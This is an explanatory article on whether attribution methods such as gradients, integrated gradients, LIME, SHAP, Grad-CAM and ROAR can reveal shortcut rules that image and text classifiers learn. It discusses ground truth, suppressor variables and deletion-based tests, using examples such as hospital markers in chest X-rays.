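# Testing whether explanation methods detect learned shortcuts when the model's true decision basis is unknown

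## Shortcut rules and the methods meant to reveal them

Explanation methods are used to find out what a trained machine-learning model relies on when it produces an output. One common use is to check that a model gets its answers from the intended evidence and not from some accident of the data. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth et al., 2021) gives a hypothetical example in which a developer trains a neural network to detect cancer in X-ray images from a general hospital and a specialised cancer centre. Cancer is much more common in the centre's images, which also have a timestamp in the top-left corner. Because training only adjusts the network to match the labels the developer supplies, the network could learn to detect the timestamp, which is an easy way to get many of the labels right. It would then fail on images from a clinic that doesn't add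 timestamps.

A shortcut rule is a decision rule that a model learned from its training data and that stops working when the data shift slightly. The term comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which used it to group many puzzling failures of neural networks. A spurious correlation, by contrast, is a property of the data. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) defines it as a correlation between the label and a feature that is irrelevant to the intended task. Some spurious correlations exist in the world, as when waterbirds mostly appear in front of water. Others, like the stamp, arise from how people collected the data.

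The correlation becomes a shortcut only if it is part of the model's decision basis, meaning the features and rules the model actually uses to reach its outputs. A network trained on the same dataset could use the tissue rather than the stamp. Even finding information about the hospital in a model's internal representation does not prove that the model uses it, as *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) points out.

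Researchers often call shortcut learning the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that appeared to understand human language. Hans was reading his questioners' faces, and could not answer when he couldn't see them. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar case, a classifier that recognised horses with excellent accuracy in a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. A heatmap of the pixels that most influenced its decision highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures carry a source tag. The classifier's decision weakened markedly when the researchers cut the tag out, and its answer changed from car to horse when they pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari.

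### Why test accuracy misses a shortcut

The horse classifier's reliance on the tags did not show in its test score. Developers usually split their data at random and keep one part for testing, so the training and test sets contain the same accidental patterns, and a rule that exploits one of them scores well on both sets.

Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network on a toy dataset of stars and moons. In the training images, stars always sat at the top right or bottom left and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network easily classified new images of the same kind, but its accuracy fell to chance once the researchers broke the link between shape and position, because it had learned only position. At least three rules fit the original data: go by shape, go by position, or count white pixels, since the moons are smaller. All three also work on a test set from the same source, so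 more test images of that kind would not distinguish them.

Something similar happens with real X-rays. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) studied 158,323 chest images from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai and 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The researchers measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random image with the disease above a random image without it (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). A network trained on images from both sources reached 0.931 on new images from the same two sources, but 0.815 on images from Indiana. Ranking the Mount Sinai and NIH images by hospital alone gave 0.861.

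They then varied the difference in pneumonia rates between the two hospitals while keeping the overall rate fixed. With equal rates, the network scored 0.739 on images from those hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. With rates of 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the score rose to 0.899 on images from those hospitals and fell to 0.641 on images from Indiana. The Indiana figures are rough because that set had only 39 cases of pneumonia. Still, a developer relying on the ordinary test score would have picked the network that did worse in Indiana.

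It is less clear which cue the pneumonia networks used. A separate network, trained to identify the hospital, was correct for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images, helped by a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image. The token was therefore available to the pneumonia networks, but this does not prove that they used it, and the hospital could also be identified from most other regions of the image.

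Testing a model at other hospitals is a good way to detect that it relies on a shortcut. COVID-19 detectors also lost half their predictive performance on outside images in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. But this test does not identify the shortcut, and it can miss shortcuts that also work at other hospitals. For example, doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, so drains can accompany the diagnosis at any hospital. Zech and colleagues warned that a network might learn to detect the drain and then miss the untreated patients who most need a diagnosis.

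To test for this, one can score images with and without drains separately. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier network with an AUC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without. That comparison works only if somebody has suspected drains and labelled them, and labels can be poor. Of five images that Pedersen and colleagues inspected by eye, three were labelled "no drain" but had a visible drain.

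A developer who already suspects the stamp hardly needs an explanation method, because they can compare the model's outputs on the same image with and without it. But Zhou and colleagues note that for almost any dataset, nobody can list every artefact beforehand. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) mentions surgical skin markings, scanner manufacturers and cues that people cannot see. Serena Booth, one of Zhou's co-authors, gave image resolution as an example in the MIT News article *How well do explanation methods for machine-learning models work?*. Explanation methods are attractive because they might reveal a shortcut that nobody thought of.

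### What the methods compute

Most methods meant to reveal shortcut rules are attribution methods, which score each input feature, such as a pixel or a word, by its importance to an output. These methods define importance differently. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude from a survey of the field that every such method makes assumptions, which are easiest to see in how the scores are calculated.

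**Gradient methods.** The gradient is the rate at which the output changes when one feature changes slightly. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) computed this rate for every pixel and displayed its size as an image called a saliency map. A variant, gradient times input, multiplies each rate by the feature's value.

Both methods use the gradient at a single point, so they can miss a feature that matters. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives an example with one feature, *x*. The output rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At *x* = 2 the gradient is zero, so both methods give the feature a score of zero, even though setting *x* to 0 would change the output from 1 to 0.

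**Integrated gradients** is their remedy. It starts from a baseline input *x′* that stands for absence, such as a black image, moves in a straight line to the actual input, and accumulates the gradients on the way. For a model *F*, feature *i* gets the score

$$\text{score}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 g_i(t)\,dt$$

Here $g_i(t)$ is the gradient of *F* with respect to feature *i* at the point a fraction *t* of the way from the baseline to the input. The integral is the average of this gradient along the line, and the factor in front of it is the change in the feature's value from baseline to input.

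In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 for the second half. The average gradient is one half and the distance is 2, so the score is 1, which equals the change in the output. In general, the scores of all features add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline. But with a black baseline, a black pixel scores zero however the network uses it, because its value equals the baseline value. A stamp in black lettering would therefore get no score for the letters themselves.

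**LIME and SHAP** use only the model's inputs and outputs, not its internals. LIME makes many copies of the input with different parts masked, records the model's output for each copy, and fits a simple linear model that gives more weight to copies resembling the original. Each coefficient is the score for one part of the input.

SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. A feature's score is the average change in the output when that feature is added to those already present, taken over every order in which the features could be added. With *d* features there are 2<sup>*d*</sup> combinations, so practical versions usually use a sample or an approximation. Both methods also need a stand-in for a missing feature, and a stand-in such as a grey patch in the corner of an X-ray may be unlike anything in the model's training data.

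**Grad-CAM** works further inside an image network, usually at the last convolutional layer, where each feature map records where in the image some learned pattern occurs. According to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the class score over each map to get a weight, adds up the weighted maps, and keeps only the positive part, which gives a coarse heatmap. In the network that Zech and colleagues used, the last convolutional layer is a 7-by-7 grid over a 224-by-224-pixel image, so a small stamp could be lost within one cell.

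**Attention weights** come from transformers, the design behind today's language models and many image models. In each layer, attention heads combine information from different positions in the input, and the weights set how much each position contributes. Many people read these weights as importance scores.

*Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (Muhumuza and Kalenzi, 2026) describes a head that attended more to the top-left corner, where hospital text often sits, than to the lungs in 62% of 200 chest X-rays. Muhumuza and Kalenzi then switched the head off in a diagnostic classifier. Predictions changed for 4.9% of those images and 5.2% of the rest, a negligible difference. They infer that other heads carry the same information, but the result would be the same if the classifier did not use the text. They had also found the head in a network pretrained on a general image collection,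 before any training on diagnoses, so its attention to the corner need not have begun as a diagnostic shortcut.

**Extracted rationales** are explanations built into a text classifier. One part of the model selects some words from the input as the rationale, and a second part predicts the label from those words alone.

**Concept activation**, best known from the method TCAV, scores a concept that the user names. The user collects examples of the concept, such as image patches with stamps, and random examples, then finds the direction in the network's internal activations that separates the two sets. TCAV reports the share of a class's images for which a small step in that direction raises the class score. The user can test for a shortcut such as stamps this way only if they already suspect it.

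**Influence functions** estimate, without retraining, how the model's result on one input would change if a given training example had been weighted slightly more or less. They are used to rank the training examples by influence, but a person still has to notice what the top ones have in common, such as a stamp.

**Rule extraction** fits a readable model, such as a decision tree or a list of if-then rules, to the original model's outputs over many inputs. This format is the closest to what an auditor wants, since a rule could in principle be "if there is a stamp, predict cancer". However, a short list can match the model on most inputs and still omit a rule that applies to only a few.

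### One decision or the whole model

A local explanation explains a single decision, and a global explanation describes the model's behavior across many inputs. Attribution scores, attention weights and rationales are local, and so are influence functions in their usual form. TCAV describes a whole class, and extracted rules usually describe the whole model.

A shortcut rule describes the model's general behaviour, so finding one from local explanations requires looking through many of them for a pattern. People are not reliable at this. Lapuschkin and colleagues inspected heatmaps by hand for all twenty categories in their photograph collection, and later wrote a program that sorts heatmaps into clusters. For horses, the program separated four strategies, two of which relied on the source tag. It also showed that a neural network was recognising aeroplanes partly by the artificial padding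 at the edges of the picture. The manual inspection had missed this, although the evidence was in the heatmaps.

An auditor can check a reported shortcut by removing the feature involved, as Lapuschkin and colleagues could by cutting out the source tag, but a report of no shortcut identifies no feature to remove. If the heatmap for an X-ray highlights the lungs, the network may be relying on the lungs, or it may be relying on the stamp while the method fails to detect this. Sundararajan and colleagues had this problem when they tried to evaluate attribution methods by experiment, because they could not tell whether the model or the method was misbehaving. A radiologist's approval does little to resolve this, since an explanation can be plausible to an expert without being faithful to the model.

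Zhou and colleagues go further and call direct evaluation on natural datasets impossible, because the correlations that an explanation method should find are by definition unknown. They and others therefore plant a decoy shortcut and test whether the method finds it. Outside such an experiment, a method's report of no shortcut can't be checked this way because there is no planted answer to compare it with.

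## What the correct explanation of a decision would be

To score an explanation, researchers need a ground truth, an independently known correct answer to compare it with. But people use this term for at least four things, which all differ in the example of the X-ray network and the stamp.

One candidate for the correct explanation is what causes the label in the world, as a genetic mutation can cause a disease. Another is what predicts the label in the data, which is a much wider category. In the two hospitals' images, both the tumour and the stamp predict cancer, although the stamp does not cause it. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature salience* that a feature can predict a label because it causes the label, results from it, or shares a common cause with it. A model can exploit all of these links equally well, and attribution methods do not distinguish between them.

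Causes and correlations are the same for every model trained on the data, but what each model uses can differ. One network might rely on the tissue and another on the stamp, so the same diagnosis of the same patient would have two different correct explanations. Finally, what people find convincing may not depend on what the model uses, since a radiologist who sees the tumour highlighted would probably accept the heatmap for either network.

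Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the model uses, and plausibility is how reasonable it looks to people. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argues that confusing the two is dangerous. Its example is a system with an extra component, trained on reasons people wrote, that writes a reason for each decision. The component will get good at writing convincing reasons, but nothing in its training ties them to how the system reached its decision.

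Faithfulness is also different from being right about the task. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes a definition by the researcher Camburu under which a sound argument for the correct answer is unfaithful if the model reached that answer some other way. For the network that relies on the stamp, "there is a tumour in the left lung" might be true and medically relevant, but it is not the reason for the network's diagnosis.

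Some common tests of explanations really measure plausibility. For text, researchers often check how closely the highlighted words match those that human annotators highlighted, as *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) describes. For images, Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025) complain in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* that an explanation often counts as good if it picks out the "correct" region, whether or not the model used that region. A method that always highlighted tumours would do very well on such a test but would never reveal that a model had relied on the stamp.

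### Why the decision basis is hard to know

The case against scoring explanations of ordinary models has four steps, and some are more solid than others.

Scoring an explanation for faithfulness requires knowing the model's decision basis, almost by definition. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that the true explanation depends on both the input and the model, so comparing a heatmap with the position of the object in the picture does not take the model into account. People want explanation methods because they cannot supply the true explanation themselves.

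A model's accuracy does not reveal its decision basis. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) quotes the statistician Leo Breiman's observation that there is often "a multitude of different descriptions" with about the same minimum error rate. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same events. Later researchers made the idea more precise by defining a Rashomon set as all models of a given type whose error is within some small tolerance of the best one's.

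The best evidence for this step comes from a study that did not use explanation methods. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On ordinary test data, the copies' accuracies all fell between 83.6% and 84.8%. But accuracy ranged from 0.0% to 66.2% on pairs in which the subject and object trade places, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where neither sentence follows from the other. A copy that scored zero accepted every such inference, so it was evidently not using word order the way the better copies were.

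Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, studied the same problem more directly. They trained pools of 100 models on each of five datasets, varying the initial weights, the order of the training data or the random switching-off of units during training. They then checked whether models that made the same prediction for the same input relied on the same features. They found evidence of differences, which they call decision-basis multiplicity. However, they measured these differences with four attribution methods. If two heatmaps differ, the models may differ, or the method may be giving unstable results for models that work in much the same way. Apicella and colleagues say that their results do not support causal claims about the models' internal mechanisms.

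One can get around this by checking behaviour as well. *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025) examined policies, meaning models that choose one action after another. It used formal verification to confirm that several policies behaved identically in their original environment, and found that their attribution scores differed. When the environment changed, the policies' behaviour diverged too, so they really did differ.

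Even perfect accuracy does not show which features a network uses. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network that reached 100% accuracy while ignoring some of the features they had designed to matter.

The third step is that reading the weights doesn't help much. A developer can print every number in a network and follow every multiplication, but none of those numbers is labeled "stamp". Zhang and colleagues write that researchers know a network's computations explicitly but still don't understand them in human terms. The same is true of much larger systems. Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, the home page of the company's interpretability research, states that nobody really knows how modern large language models work internally. This step is a claim about current methods and could become false, at least for small networks. Zhang and colleagues avoid the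 problem by setting a network's weights by hand, so that they know what it computes.

The only remaining source for the correct explanation is the explanation methods, but they are what is being tested. Using a method's output as its own answer key would always give it a perfect score. Using a second method as the key works only if there is some reason to trust it more, and the methods often disagree.

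*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) compares four common explanation methods on a single prediction by a BERT model trained to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. A gradient method ranked "eastwood" as the most important word in the sentence, integrated gradients ranked it in the middle, and both gradient times input and LIME ranked it last. A developer who suspected that the model had learned to associate certain names with good or bad reviews could not tell from these rankings whether the suspicion was right.

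Some of this conflict may come from different definitions. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers, and the gradient method here used the overall size of the gradient across that list, which is never negative. Gradient times input and LIME give signed scores. A word that pushes strongly against the predicted label could therefore rank first under the gradient method and last under the other two. The developer still has to decide which ranking to believe, and most methods are described as doing the same thing, identifying the features most relevant to the prediction.

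Explanation methods also disagree on data other than text. Rawal and colleagues used four methods to explain why a neural network predicted diabetes for one patient. SHAP and integrated gradients both gave glucose a positive score. But the patient's body mass index counted towards diabetes according to integrated gradients and against it according to SHAP.

Researchers have tried many proxies for the missing ground truth, including human judgement, gradients and changes in the predicted probability. Bastings and colleagues observe that these led to conflicting recommendations about which explanation method to use. A thesis from November 2026, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, because different proxies rest on different assumptions.

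### Checking a suspected feature without an explanation method

The last step is too strong as stated, because a developer who already suspects a feature can test it without an explanation method. Lapuschkin and colleagues did this when they pasted the source tag onto the Ferrari image.

Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, write this kind of intervention as

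$$g_j = f(\mathbf{x}) - f(\mathbf{x} \setminus S_j)$$

where $f(\mathbf{x})$ is the model's output for the original input and $f(\mathbf{x} \setminus S_j)$ is its output after someone has altered or removed the part $S_j$. If a network gives an X-ray a cancer probability of 0.9 with the stamp and 0.3 without it, the stamp's contribution is 0.6. The developer with the film reviews could do something similar by replacing "eastwood" with other names in many sentences and looking at how the predictions change.

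This is good evidence, but it can mislead. Like LIME and SHAP, it requires replacing whatever is removed, and Miró-Nicolau and colleagues warn that on natural data the replacement itself might change the output. Removal can also miss a feature the network uses. If a network can identify the hospital from either the stamp or a metal token alone, removing only the stamp won't change the output.

A bigger limitation is that somebody has to think of the stamp before testing for it. A 224-by-224 image has 50,176 pixels, which can be grouped in far too many ways to test them all. Some features, such as the image's resolution, are not groups of pixels. LIME and SHAP can be seen as attempts to automate the search, since they make many interventions on a fixed set of parts, but they can only identify parts that somebody has already defined. Rawal and colleagues add that a test of explanations should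 not share the assumptions of the methods it evaluates. A test that alters inputs may give higher scores to methods that also alter inputs.

For an ordinary model, a developer can measure an explanation method's precision but not its recall. Precision is the share of the method's reports that are correct, and the developer can check each report using interventions. Recall is the share of the model's actual shortcuts that the method reports, so calculating it requires a complete list of those shortcuts. Suppose a method reports five shortcuts in a diagnostic network and interventions confirm four of them. Its precision is 80%. Its recall is 100% if the network uses only those four shortcuts and 10% if it uses forty, but the developer would see the same results in both cases.

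Researchers who look for blindspots, groups of images on which a classifier does badly, have the same difficulty. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (2022) defines a method's discovery rate as the fraction of the true blindspots that its reports cover, a form of recall. The paper notes that even its measure of false discoveries requires the complete set of true blindspots. For shortcuts, false reports are less of a problem because a developer can test a reported stamp directly without knowing what else the network uses. Missed shortcuts are the harder problem, and they should also concern an auditor most.

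### A feature the model needs although it says nothing about the label

So far the correct answer has been whatever the model uses. Some researchers think that this is the wrong standard, and their main argument comes from a simple example, which *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) sets out. A model has to predict a label *z*, which is either 1 or −1, from two features:

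$$x_1 = z + n, \qquad x_2 = n$$

Here *n* is random noise unrelated to the label. The best model computes $x_1 - x_2$, which cancels the noise and leaves exactly *z*.

The feature $x_2$ is pure noise, so it can't predict the label by itself, but the model still needs it. If the noise follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 3, the sign of $x_1$ alone gives the correct label about 63% of the time. With both features, the model is always right. Statisticians call a feature like $x_2$ a suppressor variable because it improves predictions by removing noise from another feature.

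If the label is 1 and the noise is −3, then $x_1$ is −2, $x_2$ is −3, and the model correctly outputs −2 − (−3) = 1. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gives $x_1$ a score of −2 and $x_2$ a score of 3, so all of the positive credit goes to $x_2$, which carries no information about the label.

Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2021) give a hypothetical medical example in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*. A physiological marker would reveal a disease perfectly, except that its normal level differs between men and women. The disease is equally common in both. A good model subtracts the normal level for the patient's sex, so sex affects its output. A clinician who sees this in an explanation may wrongly conclude that sex is linked to the disease.

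*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) argues that an attribution method should assign importance only to features statistically associated with the label, a requirement it calls the statistical association property. Gradients, LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients all lack this property because they can assign importance to $x_2$. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) takes the same view and treats such attributions as errors to remove.

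Haufe and colleagues have a stronger case than may first appear, because people rarely want to know about a function for its own sake. They want to know whether a hiring model discriminates, or whether a diagnostic model has picked up on something about the hospital. If a hiring model puts weight on sex, it may be using sex to predict performance, or removing the effect of sex from some other measurement, which could make it fairer. Haufe and colleagues point out that one cannot tell which from the weights alone. The weights 1 and −1 cancel noise when two features share it, but would combine two separate pieces of evidence if the features were independent. One therefore has to know something about the data to know what the model is doing with a feature.

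They also question what it means to "use" a feature. In the example, the output always equals *z*, so it is statistically independent of $x_2$. If the noise changes, $x_1$ and $x_2$ change together and the output stays the same. But if someone edits $x_2$ in the input and leaves $x_1$ alone, the output changes by the full amount of the edit. Much of the dispute is about which of these two changes matters.

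Clark, Oliveira and colleagues tested this in practice with pictures of cats and dogs. In one training set, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark. Networks trained on it had an AUC of 0.92 on new images with the same pattern, but 0.79 on images where the watermark was equally common on both animals. This drop shows that they had learned the watermark as a shortcut. In another training set, half of the cats and half of the dogs had the watermark, so it was no help in telling them apart, though a network might still benefit from detecting it and subtracting it from the animal underneath. Networks trained on this set had an AUC of about 0.89 whether the test images had the watermark mostly on dogs, equally on both animals or not at all. Clark and colleagues conclude that "correcting" a network that only subtracts a watermark would be unnecessary and might make it worse.

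The attribution methods barely distinguished the two situations. The training set a network had learned from explained at most 3% of the variation in how much importance the methods gave the watermark. This result counts against the methods, but it does not settle the dispute about suppressors, because the experiment did not establish that the second group of networks used the watermark. The methods also highlighted watermarks for networks whose training data had none. If a network ignores the watermark, highlighting it is a mistake under any definition of a correct explanation.

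Miró-Nicolau and colleagues distinguish ground truth about the process that generated the data from ground truth about the model, and choose the latter. In their view, the correct explanation consists of the features that influence the prediction, even if the model relies on spurious or undesirable correlations.

One reason to prefer this is that a feature's link with the label is a property of the data, so it is the same for every model. In the X-ray example, both the tumour and the stamp are linked to the label. A method that highlighted both for every network would satisfy Haufe and colleagues' condition but would not help identify which network relies on the stamp. They present the condition as necessary but not sufficient. In *XAI-TRIS*, a benchmark built on this approach, Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) also acknowledge that a model may use only some of the features that predict the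 label, and that this would be equally correct.

The condition can also exclude real shortcuts. Bastings and colleagues describe a rule in which two special words appear in every affected text and their order determines the label. Neither word predicts the label by itself, so testing one word at a time would find no link, even though a model that has learned the rule depends on both words.

Suppressors can cause failures too, and Clark and colleagues accept that a shift in one can damage a model's performance. If a new hospital recorded patients' sex with the opposite code, the diagnostic model would subtract the wrong normal level and misdiagnose people, even though sex has no link with the disease. A developer trying to debug the model would want to know that it depends on the sex field.

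There is a similar dispute about how SHAP should fill in missing features. The interventional version fills them in without regard to the features already present, while the conditional version uses values that fit those features. Sarpong and Commey report that Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend the interventional version for almost every use, because the conditional one confuses association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer the conditional version for risk management, because the interventional one evaluates the model on combinations of values that never occur in real data. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) concludes that the choice depends on the application.

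The conditional version still gives credit to suppressors. In the case above, where the label is 1 and the noise is −3, the interventional version gives −2 to $x_1$ and 3 to $x_2$, just like integrated gradients. The conditional version gives about 0.39 to $x_1$ and 0.61 to $x_2$. It gives credit to $x_2$ because, once $x_1$ is known, $x_2$ determines the label.

### Which ground truth shortcut detection needs

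Explanations meant to find shortcuts should be scored against the model's behaviour, because a correlation in the data is a shortcut only if the model uses it.

The two standards also lead to different mistakes, and one is easier to fix. If a method reports that the diagnostic model depends on the patient's sex, the developer can use a few lines of code to compare sex with the diagnosis in the training data, find no link, and start to suspect a suppressor. If the method leaves sex out because sex has no link with the disease, the developer has no reason to look at it and may discover the dependence only when a hospital changes its coding.

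Haufe and colleagues are right, however, that a faithful explanation is not enough to identify a shortcut. "The model uses the watermark" could describe a network that identifies dogs by the watermark or one that subtracts it to detect the dog more accurately. To tell these apart, a developer needs to know how the watermark relates to the label in the training data and whether that relation will hold where the model will be used. Clark and colleagues note that some such relations are stable, for instance when one gene causes both a disease and a harmless change that is visible on a scan. A model that relies on the visible change may keep working for different groups of patients.

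Researchers in a decoy experiment tie the decoy to the label, so once they have verified that the model uses it, both sides would count a method that finds it as correct. The two sides disagree about how to grade the rest of the heatmap. If a network uses background pixels to correct for the lighting, Haufe and colleagues would count highlighting those pixels as an error, while Miró-Nicolau and colleagues would count it as correct.

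## Substitutes for ground truth on ordinary data

When nobody has planted a shortcut, researchers have to score explanations against something other than the model's decision basis. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) reviewed 362 publications and sorted the more than 400 explanation metrics they found into 41 groups. Five kinds matter most for shortcuts: agreement with people, deleting features, deleting features and retraining, randomising the model, and agreement with another explanation method. All five are useful, but a method can score well on any of them and miss a shortcut, or score badly and find one.

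### Agreement with people

The most intuitive measure is how well an explanation matches the words that annotators marked in a text or the outline of the object in an image. For images, one version is the share of positive attribution that falls inside the outline, so a heatmap with 80% of its positive attribution on a traffic sign gets 0.8.

Scoring explanations against human annotations assumes that the model uses the same evidence as a person, so it rewards explanations that seem plausible to people. Zhou and colleagues point out that a text classifier might reach high accuracy through grammatical quirks that no annotator would mark. A faithful explanation of that classifier would score badly. For some tasks, people don't know what to annotate. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* notes that networks can identify sex and race from brain scans,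 while clinicians generally can't name features that would let them do so reliably. And because objects tend to be near the middle of a photograph, a heatmap that always highlights the middle can score well without using any information from the model.

Developers also use the measure to check the model. They trust the heatmap and suspect that the model learned a shortcut if much of the heatmap lies on the background. Backgrounds can be informative. In *Noise or Signal* (2020), classifiers trained on backgrounds alone reached about 40–50% accuracy, compared with 11% for guessing. *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (2026) found that several networks still detect some classes in the background when the object is covered. For example, predictions of "basketball" often coincide with players and the court.

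But the background can legitimately help a network classify an image, as Sielemann, Barner and colleagues (2025) found in *Measuring the Effect of Background on Classification and Feature Importance*. They rendered artificial images of 82 kinds of German traffic sign, placing each sign in likely surroundings for some training sets, such as a wildlife warning in the countryside, and in random surroundings for others. They then used SHAP to measure the share of positive attribution that fell on the sign. For one network tested on triangular signs, the share was 0.58 after training with likely surroundings and 0.62 after training with random ones, so the measure responded to the correlation between sign and background.

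A harmless change in the task had a larger effect on the share, which rose to 0.66 when the same type of network was trained only on triangular signs, still in their likely surroundings. Sielemann and colleagues' explanation is that a network that must distinguish triangles from circles needs to find the sign's edge, which involves the pixels around it. The smaller task also had 25 classes instead of 82, so shape may not be the whole reason. Either way, a developer who read the lower share as evidence of a shortcut would mostly be measuring the difficulty of the task. The background correlation did little damage here, since all the networks were more than 99% accurate even with random surroundings.

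An explanation's agreement with human judgment is still worth measuring if people have to understand and act on the explanation. In a search for shortcuts, a heatmap that highlights the background is a reason to investigate the background by other means.

### Deleting the highlighted features

Deletion tests don't rely on human opinion. The tester removes features one step at a time, from highest score to lowest, and records the model's output after each step. If the explanation is faithful, the output should fall quickly. Removing the lowest-scoring features first should leave the output almost unchanged. The test assumes that removing an important feature changes the output, and that deleting it has no other effect on the model.

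Zhou and colleagues show that the first assumption fails for a model that computes an OR function. Suppose a network predicts cancer if an X-ray has a stamp or a metal token, and a particular X-ray has both.

| Features left in the image | Output |
|---|---|
| Stamp and token | 1 |
| Token only | 1 |
| Stamp only | 1 |
| Neither | 0 |

Removing only the stamp or only the token changes the output by 1 − 1 = 0, so a test that deletes one feature at a time makes both look useless, although together they determine the prediction. If the tester deletes them one after the other, the second gets all the credit, and reversing the order reverses the result. SHAP would give each feature a score of one half, which is sensible, but the one-at-a-time test would count both scores as mistakes.

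Deleting features in pairs would solve this case, but it would fail if there were three redundant cues, and there are too many larger groups to test them all.

The second assumption fails because a model may never have seen an image with a hole in it. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) shows a classifier that correctly detects a tumour in a brain scan but predicts "healthy" when irrelevant parts of the scan are blacked out, although the tumour is still visible. A deletion test would score those irrelevant parts as important. *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* describes a similar problem with a photograph of a garden spider. Covering the spider made the network detect "garden spider" in the surrounding web, and the same mask had the same effect on a copy of the photograph in which part of the picture had been inpainted (filled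 in artificially). This was a single image, but it suggests that the mask itself was influencing the network.

Sridhar and colleagues propose a correction that takes little computation: they adjust the classifier's output scores with a small linear function, trained so that predictions on masked inputs match those on the originals. LIME and SHAP then gave better explanations of predictions on brain scans, but the researchers judged this by whether the top features alone preserved the prediction, a test that also removes features. The explanations also describe the corrected classifier, which differs slightly from the developer's original.

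Deletion is still a good way to check a specific report, especially with a control. If replacing the stamp with ordinary background changes the diagnosis on many X-rays, and replacing other patches of the same size does not, the network very probably relies on the stamp.

### Deleting and retraining

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how much unfamiliar inputs distort deletion tests. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. An ordinary network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A network trained from scratch on photographs damaged the same way reached 63.53%, so most of the useful information was still there.

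Their remedy is called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". It has four steps:

1. Run the explanation method on every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-scoring pixels, say the top 30%, with an average colour.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the altered images.
4. Measure how far their accuracy has fallen, and repeat with other percentages.

A larger fall means a better score. By this standard, gradients and integrated gradients did no better than ranking the pixels at random. Some methods that combine scores from many noisy copies of an image did much better.

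Retraining makes the altered images familiar, but it also replaces the model under study. ROAR relies on the new network's accuracy to show which features the original network used. Two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, that both always equal the label illustrate Zhou and colleagues' objection. The original network uses only $x_1$, and a faithful explanation method identifies $x_1$ as the important feature. When the tester deletes $x_1$ and retrains, the new network uses $x_2$ instead, and accuracy stays at 100%. A tester following ROAR would conclude that $x_1$ was unimportant and reject the correct explanation.

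If there is also a third feature, $x_3$, that is pure noise, ROAR can even score the wrong explanation higher. Suppose the network uses only $x_1$, and one method ranks the features $x_1, x_3, x_2$ while another ranks them $x_2, x_1, x_3$. Deleting the first method's top two features leaves $x_2$, and the retrained network is still perfectly accurate. Deleting the second method's top two leaves only noise, and accuracy falls to chance. ROAR therefore scores the second method higher, even though its top feature played no part in the original network's decisions.

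Hooker and colleagues recommend checking for redundant features by deleting increasing shares of the pixels and looking for a sudden fall in accuracy when the last copy of the information disappears. This can reveal that the data contain several copies, but not which of them the original network used, which an auditor needs to know.

A retrained network can also use the positions of the deleted pixels as a cue to the correct label, as *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out. For example, if a method deletes exactly the pixels that make up a bird, the network can still recognize the bird from the shape of the deleted region.

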